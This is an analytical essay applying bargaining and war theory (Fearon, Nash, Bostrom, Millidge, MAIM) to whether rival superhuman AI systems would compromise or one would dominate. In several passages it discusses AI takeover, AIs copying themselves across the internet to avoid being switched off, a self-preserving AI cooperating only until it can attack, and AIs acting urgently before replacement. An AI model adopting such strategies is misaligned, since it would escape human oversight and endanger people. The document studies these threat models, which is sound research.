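# Bargaining among superhuman AI systems: when a balance of power forces compromise and when a dominant system need not negotiate

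## Bargaining, dominance and the terms of the debate

AI development may eventually produce several systems that are much more capable than people and have different goals. Writers on AI disagree about how such systems would treat one another. Most of their analytical tools come from older fields, chiefly the economic theory of bargaining and political scientists' work on why states go to war.

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each control a large stock of computers, power plants and factories, and each wants all the resources for a different purpose. Either could attack by breaking into the other's data centres or turning human governments against it, but an attack would destroy some of the resources they both want. Would they settle, and would the answer change if A were certain to win?

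### Singletons, multipolar outcomes and decisive advantage

A superhuman AI system, as the term is used here, outperforms the best people at nearly every task that matters for gaining power, such as research, planning, persuasion and hacking. It can still be bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry. This definition is somewhat less demanding than the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave for superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

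*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The definition is broad enough to include a democratic world republic, or a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. A singleton may also contain many agents with separate goals, as a liberal state does. It can therefore arise without one AI having beaten the rest. Two rivals would also create one by binding themselves to a common authority that no outsider could threaten.

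A multipolar outcome is a lasting state in which several powerful agents coexist and none can overrule the others. Arnold and Dakara define the term more loosely in *Multipolar Scenarios*, as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2018) describes a multipolar scenario in which outside causes, such as international treaties, prevent AI agents from becoming dominant, but allows that a later change in power relations could still produce a singleton.

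Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not suffice today. Takahashi prefers a stricter test, under which the holder must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. Neither definition accounts for what the winner would lose. A system certain to prevail, but only by losing half its hardware, would have some reason to consider an offer.

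### The bargaining range

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) set out the standard model of bargaining under the threat of war. Fearon, a political scientist, wanted to know why rational states ever go to war when both sides know in advance that fighting will destroy something. Whatever the war's outcome, both would have done better to agree to it beforehand and keep what the fighting consumed. This holds even when each side expects to gain more from the war than it loses by fighting.

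The formal version is short. Let the prize be worth 1, and let x be the share that A receives under a deal, which leaves 1 − x for B. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB, in the same units as the prize. Assume for now that each side values a share in proportion to its size. A's expected result from fighting is then

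p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA,

and B's is 1 − p − cB. These are the disagreement payoffs, what each party expects to get if they strike no deal. A prefers a deal whenever x is greater than p − cA. B prefers a deal whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer any deal in which

p − cA < x < p + cB.

The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is cA + cB, the combined losses that fighting would inflict on A and B whoever wins, so there is room for a deal as long as that total is above zero.

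Suppose A and B are evenly matched, with p = 0.5, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is worth 0.4 to each of them, so A will accept any share above 0.4, and B will agree to any share for A below 0.6. In Fearon's own illustration, two players can split $100, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31. The $20 is twice as large a share of the prize as the 0.1 in the first example, so the range of splits that both players prefer to war is also twice as wide.

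If A grows stronger and p rises to 0.8 while the costs stay the same, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9, which is better for A but as wide as before. IGCC (2025), an essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, concludes that relative power determines who gains more from a settlement but does not change the probability of war. If one side will clearly win, the other can capitulate at the outset and spare both the costs of fighting. The basic model therefore gives no reason to expect peace from parity alone or conquest from superiority alone. At p = 1 the range runs from 0.9 to 1, so B can hope for a share only if fighting would still be costly for A.

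The model sets the prize at 1, so cA measures A's losses relative to what A stands to gain by winning. Fearon points out that two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense, even if neither expects much damage. The same would hold for two AIs whose goals barely conflict.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to conflict between AI systems and people, whether the AI side is a lone superintelligence, a swarm of copies or a union of different AIs. In his version, war destroys a fraction d of the prize. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, A expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, as in the example above. The two versions give different results when the parties are unequal. At p = 0.9, with the same d, destruction lowers A's expected result by 0.18 and B's by only 0.02, because B expected only 0.1 to begin with, so most of the saving from peace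 goes to A. Goldstein nonetheless thinks that models of this kind stop being interesting once one side is vastly stronger, because that side's costs of conflict shrink too.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the parties' estimates of it differ. The prize must be divisible, or the parties must be able to make it divisible with side-payments. And neither party can be risk-seeking, so each must like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon finds this last assumption plausible for states, because leaders normally want to keep the territory and power they have.

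That reason does not automatically apply to AIs. Suppose each system values a share x at x², so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. If each has an even chance of winning a fight and loses 0.1 by fighting, the fight is worth 0.4 to each. Each would then need more than 0.63 of the prize to prefer a split, so no split satisfies both. Both would do better by tossing a fair coin for the whole prize, which gives each an expected value of 0.5 and avoids the losses from fighting. Fearon suggests lotteries for indivisible prizes, and cites Mafia bosses who apparently avoided internal wars by using them to allocate construction contracts.

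### Which division?

The range does not determine a division. In the example with costs of 0.1, A would like to end up near 0.6 and B would like to keep A near 0.4. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one point. He listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. No other available outcome should be better for both parties than the one chosen. If the parties' situations are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the outcome. The solution must also not depend on the units used to measure each party's satisfaction.

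The rule is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. With p = 0.5 and costs of 0.1, A gains x − 0.4 from a deal and B gains (1 − x) − 0.4, or 0.6 − x. The product (x − 0.4)(0.6 − x) reaches its maximum at x = 0.5, an equal split. For any odds and costs that leave the whole range between 0 and 1, the solution is the midpoint of the range:

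x = p + (cB − cA)/2.

A's share rises with its own strength and with B's vulnerability. If cB rises to 0.3 while everything else stays the same, the range becomes 0.4 to 0.8 and A's share rises to 0.6, although A is no more likely to win.

Equal gains are specific to prizes that can be divided like money. In one of Nash's examples, two people, Bill and Jack, have no money and can only barter nine objects, including a pen worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for the pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each measured on his own scale. Two AIs with different goals might resemble Bill and Jack more than two people splitting a sum of money, since each may hold things that the other values more.

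Nash assumed that the parties are equally skilled bargainers and that each fully knows the other's preferences. He also restricted the paper to cases in which neither can affect the other's well-being without consent, a condition that the threat of war plainly violates. The calculation above avoids this problem by treating the result of war as a given. But a party that expects its rival to bargain by Nash's rule has a reason to change that result beforehand, for instance by building weapons whose main use is to raise cB, and bargaining then becomes hard to distinguish from extortion. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) treated the general two-person case, deriving a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself.

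### Making the division stick

The parties must agree on a division and also make sure that each of them keeps its promise. An arrangement that makes agreement easy can still do little to ensure compliance. In the coin toss, for example, both gamblers prefer the toss to war beforehand. Afterwards the loser holds nothing while an attack is still worth 0.4, so the loser will attack unless something prevents it.

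An equal split is more stable between two evenly matched parties that are not gamblers. Each holds 0.5 and would expect 0.4 from attacking. The agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, so no outside power is needed to compel them. This holds only while the odds of winning and the losses from fighting stay roughly the same. If A's chance of winning later rose to 0.8, A would expect 0.7 from war and would no longer be satisfied with half the prize. B may foresee this and refuse the deal today, which Fearon calls a commitment problem.

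Within a state, courts and police enforce contracts. States have no such authority above them, and AIs stronger than every government presumably would not either. They could watch each other and stay armed, but Bostrom observes that arms races use up resources even when they do not end in war. The basic model leaves this out. In the evenly matched example, if guarding the peace took 0.1 from each side, each would be left with 0.4, the same as it would expect from war.

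The forum page of *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, includes the suggestion that AIs might make agreements they literally cannot break. Such complete enforcement would in effect turn a multipolar scenario into a unipolar one, whose goals are a compromise among the AIs' original goals.

### Four positions

Writers who accept most of this framework still reach four different conclusions about superhuman AIs. The first is that a balance of power will force them to compromise. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, holds that coalitions would check any system that tried to dominate. The second is that a single system will become dominant. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and describes how an agency with a decisive technological lead could keep the rest from catching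 up. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in a 2019 post that even gradual AI progress can give one party such a lead. The third is that rival AIs could merge into one agent or jointly build a new one and hand it their resources, an idea Wei Dai and Tim Freeman proposed on SL4, an early internet mailing list about advanced AI. The fourth is that parties of broadly comparable strength may well go to war even when a deal would leave both better off. Goldstein argues this about AI and humanity, and takes his main reasons from Fearon's work on states.

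## The case that a balance of power forces compromise

In Fearon's model, an even balance of power does not by itself make peace more likely, so the case that it would force superhuman AIs to compromise needs another premise. Possible premises are that each system could ruin the others, that weaker systems would ally against the strongest, that a share of a vast prize is nearly as good as all of it, and that distance will eventually make conquest too hard. These premises come from different writers, some of whom were arguing for something else.

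### Mutual vulnerability

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe two entities that want to survive and know they can destroy each other, like two nuclear-armed countries. Peace between them is stable if both see that attacking could get them destroyed too. Bengio and colleagues also observe that deals between people tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict.

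The prospect of destruction restrains each side more than uncertainty about the winner, which still leaves each a chance of coming out ahead. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning, and retaliation would destroy everything either could win. In the model, each then has costs of 0.5 and expects nothing from war, so the bargaining range runs from 0 to 1. A would rather accept even a tenth of the prize than attack. But B would too, which gives each a reason to threaten a war it does not want in the hope of getting the other nine tenths.

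This kind of peace depends on the victim's ability to strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work), derives a condition for a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and I the up-front cost of attacking. The strike breaks even when the value of winning is

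V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With D = 10 and I = 1, an attacker with an even chance of disarming its enemy needs a prize worth 12 to justify attacking. The required prize rises to 100 if the chance is 0.1 and falls to about 2.2 if it is 0.9. Two equally strong AIs might each be able to disarm the other, in which case whichever moved first would win, so equal strength alone does not ensure compromise.

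According to the paper, the AGI race has no equivalent of a second strike, because a developer whose AGI does what the developer wants will dominate its rival in every domain. This assumes that the first AGI brings total dominance, which is disputed. An AI might also have its own way of surviving an attack. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system with strong hacking skills could copy itself onto many computers across the internet, which would make it much harder to switch off. These copies might give the AI a second strike, as missile submarines do for a nuclear power, if they had enough hardware and electricity to retaliate.

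Bengio and colleagues doubt that people and superhuman AIs would have a balance like the one between nuclear powers, since the more advanced side might find a way to destroy the other with high certainty. Their reasoning supports compromise only among systems that can still hurt one another.

### Coalitions against a leader

Several AIs are unlikely to be exactly equal in strength, but Beren Millidge argues that a balance of power doesn't require this, because a leader that could beat any one rival could still lose to several together. Suppose the leader has a strength of 40 and three rivals have 20 each. The leader is twice as strong as each rival, but the three have a combined strength of 60.

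Millidge takes the idea from strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which more land brings more science and soldiers, which bring more land. Against computer opponents, a small lead tends to grow into certain victory, but human opponents understand this and form alliances to contain the leader. Millidge thinks coalitions are much stronger in games than they were in history because players can talk to one another instantly, which historical empires could not do. In this respect, AIs would presumably be more like the players than the empires.

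The coalition has to act before the leader outgrows it. If the leader's strength doubles every year while its rivals' grows by half, the leader is behind 80 to 90 after one year but ahead 160 to 135 after two. Millidge therefore makes an exception for extremely fast growth, though he thinks the conditions he sets for a runaway lead are unlikely to hold. In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, Wu (2022) adds that a rival needs only enough power to resist, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to dominate. Wu's example is the atomic bomb. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb test came in 1945, and other countries could work from the same science in the meantime. One example is weak evidence for a general rule, but a gap between discovery and usable power would give a coalition time to form.

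The leader could try to split the coalition by offering one rival a generous share. Together they would have 60 against 40. Once they had won, however, the rival would be alone with a partner at least twice as strong and could rely only on that partner's promise. The commitment problem, which usually hinders agreements, here gives the rival a reason to refuse. The coalition would face the same problem, since its members might wonder which of them would become the next leader.

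Such a stalemate need not be peaceful. In Millidge's games, shifting alliances usually settle into two nearly equal blocs that spend the rest of the game at war. He notes in a footnote that the games are zero-sum and that real AIs may want other things, such as matter and energy. They could then agree to share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. He calls this an obvious equilibrium but leaves it for a later post.

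Whether the AIs compromise therefore depends partly on what they want. Two agents that care only about being stronger than each other have almost nothing to bargain over. Even a war destroys nothing they value if it weakens both equally. Millidge assumes agents like these, which maximise relative power, when he says that the stalemate could last indefinitely. His argument gives a good reason to expect several powers to survive if none pulls too far ahead early, but they will compromise only if they also want something they can divide.

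### When a share is nearly as good as the whole

In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could expand the world's resources so much that fighting over them would make little sense. Economists call an outcome Pareto-preferred if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Drexler calls the set of outcomes in which everyone gains a great deal "Paretotopia".

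Drexler measures the value of resources by their logarithm, so each doubling adds the same amount of value. He compares a world in which total resources grow by 50% with one in which they grow a thousandfold. For two parties that start with equal holdings, the table shows the change in each one's utility, in base-10 logarithms, under two ways of dividing the new total.

| | Total grows by half | Total grows 1000-fold |
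|---|---|---|
| Either party, with half the total | +0.18 | +3.00 |
| A party that takes 90% | +0.43 | +3.26 |
| The party left with 10% | −0.52 | +2.30 |

After modest growth, a party left with 10% is worse off than when it started, but after the thousandfold expansion it is 200 times richer. Taking 90% instead of half adds about 0.26 utility in both cases, but the attempt risks far more in the second. If failure would return a party to its starting holdings, it should accept up to a 59% chance of failure after modest growth, but only about 8% after the thousandfold expansion.

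In his 2024 essay, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler acknowledges that using logarithms here makes the step from $100 million to $200 million as valuable as the step from $100,000 to $200,000, although most people earning $100,000 would care much more about the second. His argument therefore needs the parties to make, in effect, a single decision, looking ahead from their present position to the whole expansion. If they decide in many small steps, each step offers a new chance to get ahead and may put only a little at risk.

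In a starker example, two evenly matched AIs fight over 10^10 units of resources. The winner gets everything and the loser keeps one unit. If utility is log10 of resources, winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0, so an even gamble is worth 5. Half the prize is worth log10(5 × 10^9), or about 9.7. An AI with this utility would prefer any share above 100,000 units, or 0.001% of the prize, to an even fight. It would need to be about 97% certain of winning to give up a half share and attack. These results hold even though the example leaves out the costs of war.

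If A's chance of winning is 0.9, A will accept anything above a tenth of the prize, and B will accept anything above ten units. Nash's rule then gives A about 89% of the prize. With this utility and a very large prize, the rule gives each side a share close to its chance of winning. This is roughly the division in proportion to power that Millidge suggests.

An AI that values every unit equally has no such motive. It values half the prize and an even chance at all of it equally, at about 5 billion each. It will prefer a settlement only because fighting destroys part of the prize. If war destroys a tenth of it, the gamble is worth only 4.5 billion and half becomes the better option. For the logarithmic AI, the same destruction lowers the value of the gamble only from 5 to 4.98.

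Drexler bases his assumption on how people value wealth. He notes that some desires can be satisfied, and that many people can use the same information at once without leaving less for anyone. He also accepts that a wish for power over others would remain a problem. His talk mostly treats AI as services that people use, so he does not need to show that an AI with its own goals would share these preferences. An AI that wanted to make as many copies of an object as possible might well value the last unit of matter as much as the first.

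Even parties with the right preferences would have to settle early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes that the United States and China could agree, before either knows who will win the race to superintelligence, that the winner will share power. Each would be better off with a guaranteed 20% than with a 20% chance of everything. On the logarithmic scale above, the guaranteed share is worth 9.3 and the gamble is worth 2. The paper also warns that the winner will no longer have an incentive to share once superintelligence exists. On the same scale, the whole prize is still worth slightly more than half of it. An AI with logarithmic preferences would therefore gain very little by breaking the agreement, but even a small gain would be reason enough to break it if the AI were certain to get away with it.

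### Defence across interstellar distances

Distance could reduce that temptation. Millidge thinks war over long distances in space mostly favours the defender, given enough time to prepare, so an AI established in a region would be very hard to dislodge. He gives no argument for this, but it is plausible, because an attacker would have to carry its forces across light years, while the defender could draw on the energy and matter of its own star system. Still, no one has any experience of such wars, and a defender with large, fixed installations might see a fast-moving weapon only shortly before it struck.

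If Millidge is right, AIs could divide space and keep to the division without much trust. Suppose each holds half the prize and an attack has a one-in-ten chance of capturing the other half. The attack gains 5% of the prize on average, so it is not worth launching if the attacker would lose more than that by fighting. Doubling the attacker's chances would raise the expected gain only to 10%. The split could therefore survive moderate changes in relative strength that would upset many other agreements.

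Distance would not protect the AIs' territory at first. Millidge estimates that a settlement in a distant galaxy might take thousands or even millions of years to become hard to displace. In the meantime, an AI that controlled most of the Sun's energy might be able to stop its rivals from launching probes. It could then claim most of the reachable universe even while those rivals survived on Earth. Any agreement to divide space would therefore need to protect each party's launches long before its settlements were secure.

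At closer range, it is much less clear whether attack or defence has the advantage. Drexler claims that purely defensive systems could keep parties secure even when their resources are unequal. This would help them escape the security dilemma, in which weapons built by one side for defence look threatening to the other. He defers the supporting argument. Bengio and colleagues give an example that favours attack, in which an AI could secretly prepare an engineered virus and people would then need months or years to develop and produce a vaccine. That example concerns an attack on human societies, so it is weaker evidence about AIs attacking each other's computers.

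Strong defences deter an attack by making it likely to fail, while mutual vulnerability makes even a successful attack ruinous because the victim can still retaliate. A defence good enough to stop retaliation would make conquest safer for whichever AI had it first.

### Compromise while no one can win

If AI capabilities rise gradually, there may also be a long period in which no system can defeat all the others combined. Trying to take over would then be risky, and a system could often gain more easily by trading, accumulating property and working under laws that other AIs also help enforce. Each generation of AIs might also expect a newer one to overtake it, which would give it a reason to support rules that protect the property of obsolete systems.

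Bengio and colleagues think that a deal between people and a self-preserving AI would probably hold only until the AI could take over. The same reasoning applies between AIs. If a system expects its chance of winning to rise from 0.2 to 0.9 over ten years, it has good reason to cooperate for ten years and then attack. Gradual progress produces a lasting compromise only if the other systems improve too, or if the parties use the time to build institutions and defences that make a later attack unattractive.

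The prospect of replacement can also have the opposite effect. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI might act urgently if it knows a new version will replace it, even if it isn't sure its plan would work. An obsolete system can wait if it trusts the law to protect it, because it then doesn't expect to lose everything.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might try to maintain a balance of power before any AI can upset it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They could start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, attack data centres with missiles or bombs. Knowing this, states would hesitate to make the attempt.

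Hendrycks and colleagues regard this standoff as the default because AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and sabotage. They want states to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections. They do not intend it to last indefinitely. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack, but MAIM relies on preemption. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

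The main objection is that rivals may not see a breakthrough in time. Jason Ross Arnold makes this argument in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but a decisive advance might come from a new algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies had on comparable systems, and senior American policymakers said it surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to report, or in many laboratories at once. And a government that discovers foreign spies in its AI projects may not be able to tell whether they came to monitor the work or steal it.

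Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a new design and act too late. Each side would also know that the other might strike out of fear, which would give both a reason to strike first.

Other critics have similar doubts. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, contrasts these unclear lines with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an obvious line to cross.

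Hendrycks and Khoja replied in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say any race to superintelligence would have these problems. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They say that in most projections this process takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. Inspections would make the process easier to see, and the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. They also say red lines need not be exact. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive it must be.

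The point about visibility is a fair reason to prefer MAIM to an uncontrolled race, but it does not show that MAIM would be stable. Stability depends largely on whether a recursion would take months to years, as estimated, and on whether states accept inspections before they need them. If a recursion took only a few weeks, Hendrycks and Khoja would want earlier red lines with a wider safety margin, and crossing those would be harder to distinguish from ordinary AI development.

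Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, object that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having rivals destroy it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

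Such protection could undermine the arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance may make covert sabotage less and less practical. If AI projects could also resist cyberattacks, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that others might see as a drastic escalation. Each state would have to leave its most valuable project exposed, even though it would be safer if only its own project were protected. Superhuman AIs that relied on mutual vulnerability would have the same incentive to protect themselves.

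## The case that one system becomes dominant

A balance of power among AIs lasts only while none of them gets too far ahead. Writers who expect a single system to become dominant think the first AI to pass a certain level could improve faster than its rivals and then keep them from catching up. They disagree about how fast progress would have to be and how large a lead would be enough.

### From a lead to permanent control

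In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether one system becomes dominant depends mainly on the speed of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, two independent projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time, because the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else began. If it lasts years or decades, several projects could go through it together without any of them getting far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. At speeds in between, either could happen.

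Bostrom compares these speeds with six twentieth-century superpower races for strategically important technologies. The side that came second trailed by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. If a takeoff lasted two weeks, even a one-month lead would let the leader finish before its rival started.

A takeoff lasting a year could also produce a winner if most of the progress came near the end. In one of Bostrom's examples, two projects each take nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world do. Each then takes three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom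 thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

Followers normally benefit from copying the leader, which narrows the gap. Bostrom compares this to cycling, in which a rider close behind another is sheltered from the wind but loses that shelter by falling too far back. Similarly, a follower that fell too far behind might be unable to use the leader's discoveries if they depended on technology it lacked. The leader could also guard its secrets better or sabotage its competitors' research.

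IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which concerns the United States and China, describes how one state could become dominant. A country far enough ahead in AI could interfere with its adversaries' AI projects while it built up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. It would not need military superiority at the start. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* adds that if several groups hold a decisive advantage at different times, at least one of them will probably use it to entrench itself.

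Bostrom thinks a singleton, once established, might be permanently stable. A state that stagnates can lose people to emigration, fall behind its competitors or be invaded, but a singleton has no competitors. Good enough surveillance and security technology could also let it suppress challenges from within. No regime has controlled the whole world, so there is little evidence on how long one would last. An AI would at least avoid the problem of finding a successor when a ruler dies.

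### Why an AI might use its advantage

A government with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it, as the United States did while it alone had nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence* lists several factors that inhibit people and human organisations from taking over the world, and argues that these factors might inhibit an AI less.

A state will not normally risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion, but an AI that valued every unit of resources equally might. People also follow rules that forbid some actions whatever the benefits, or stop looking for something better once they have enough. An AI that simply picked the action with the best expected result would do neither.

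Human leaders also hold back for practical reasons. They may not know how strong their position is or what would happen if they used it. They need soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey or overthrow them, and conquest takes a lot of resources. Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI to be less confused about its position, and perhaps able to take over with few resources. Its parts need not have preferences of their own, so a rival might have no disgruntled insiders to bribe.

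The strength of this argument depends on how the developers build the AI. They might give it strict prohibitions, or preferences that a modest share of resources would satisfy. Thousands of copies working on separate tasks would also not necessarily remain loyal to a common plan. Risk aversion, however, would protect the AI's rivals mainly while they still had some chance of defeating it.

### What a lead is worth

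The length of a lead matters less than how much the leader can improve during it. If capability doubles every T days and the follower trails by L days on the same path, the leader is

2^(L/T)

times as capable as the follower. The table shows the result for two lags.

| Doubling time | 30-day lag | 180-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 30 days | 2 times | 64 times |
| 7 days | about 20 times | about 55 million times |

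Growth would almost certainly hit physical limits before reaching the last figure. But the table shows how a modest lead in time could become an enormous lead in capability without getting any longer. Suppose capability doubles every 120 days up to some threshold and every 7 days beyond it. A leader that is 30 days ahead is only 1.2 times as capable as its rival when it crosses the threshold. By the time the rival crosses it, the leader is about 20 times as capable.

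These ratios compare AI models, not military power. A model that scores twice as well on a test of research ability might design better weapons, but its owner would still have to build them. A modest difference in test scores could also hide a large lead in the one skill that decides a conflict, such as breaking into secure computers.

The economic obstacle to dominance is large. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That takes about 13 doublings. Assuming productivity grew in step with capability, the team would need a lead of roughly three months if capability doubled every seven days, but more than four years if it doubled every 120 days.

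One participant objected that the team could aim at a smaller target, such as the armed forces of the major powers, or steal what others produced. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. He thought a dominant company would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. He allowed an exception for a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research capacity quickly became the world's most valuable asset, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. That would be much less likely if others saw the change coming and bid for the same assets.

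### Whether improvement speeds up or slows down

If the rate of improvement is proportional to current capability raised to some power a, the value of a determines whether the leader's relative advantage grows or shrinks. When a is 1, the doubling time is constant and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays fixed. When a is greater than 1, doublings get faster and the ratio grows. When a is less than 1, doublings get slower and the ratio gradually shrinks toward 1.

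Bostrom models the accelerating case with an AI that becomes easier to improve as it becomes more capable. Before the crossover, outside effort doubles its capability every 18 months. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the equations make capability infinite 18 months after the crossover. If a rival follows the same path one month behind, the leader is only 4% more capable when it reaches the crossover. It is twice as capable 17 months later, and about 11 times as capable at 17.9 months. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration and expects physical limits to prevent infinite growth.

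With a = 0.5, by contrast, capability grows with the square of time. A leader with a six-month head start is about 1.8 times as capable as its rival after two years, but only about 1.1 times as capable after ten.

Millidge thinks the slowing case is more likely, though he is far from certain. He argues that an AI can gain a runaway lead only if its capability doubles in much less time than its closest rival needs to catch up. He doubts this will happen, partly because AI performance improves as a power law in training resources, so each further gain requires a much larger investment. Training methods also seem to have become more efficient at a roughly constant rate even though the field has grown rapidly, which suggests that researchers are getting less out of each additional unit of effort.

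Faster thinking also cannot remove some delays. Training a successor to today's large models commonly takes three to six months, so a leader with a six-month head start might fit in only one or two generations before its rival caught up. More chips and power plants would take months or years to build. Today's large models also produce at most a few thousand tokens, or word fragments, per second. Early writers on AI takeoff sometimes imagined much faster progress, with a system that could think at the speed of a computer processor and double its abilities within hours or even seconds.

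This evidence doesn't settle the value of a. Training performance usually means error in predicting text, and a small reduction in that error might produce a large gain in strategic ability. The constant improvement in training methods also occurred while people did most of the research. Millidge notes that an AI might learn new skills while it runs, as people do, or improve the software around the model without training a new one. Either would shorten each round of improvement, although people's attempts to improve their own thinking have mostly been disappointing.

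Even an AI that pulled ahead of its rivals by improving itself would have to turn its intelligence into power before they caught up. Winning elections or buying up most of the world's chips would probably take years. If the lead lasted only months, the AI would need a faster method, and Millidge considers cyberattacks the most obvious candidate.

### Dominance after gradual progress

Some writers think one system could become dominant without a sudden takeoff. Sotala (2016) made an early case for this in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. Kokotajlo (2019) argues from the assumption that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster.

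He argues that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a modern air force would easily defeat one with aircraft from three decades earlier. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should have the same effect. Companies often have leads that long, and secrets are easier to keep in a company than in a national economy.

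Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 300 ideas that no one else has. If its competitors discover 100 ideas a year, they need three years to catch up. If they speed up to 1,000 a year, they need less than four months.

He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the distance between the cars grows while the time gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of a project's progress comes from public research, most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The leader's lead in distance then grows only slightly, and its lead in time shrinks greatly.

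Faster progress shortens the time a leader needs to stay ahead, but it also shortens the time its existing secrets keep it ahead, so it does not turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. When a commenter said the correction left the main claim intact, Kokotajlo replied that his core argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion.

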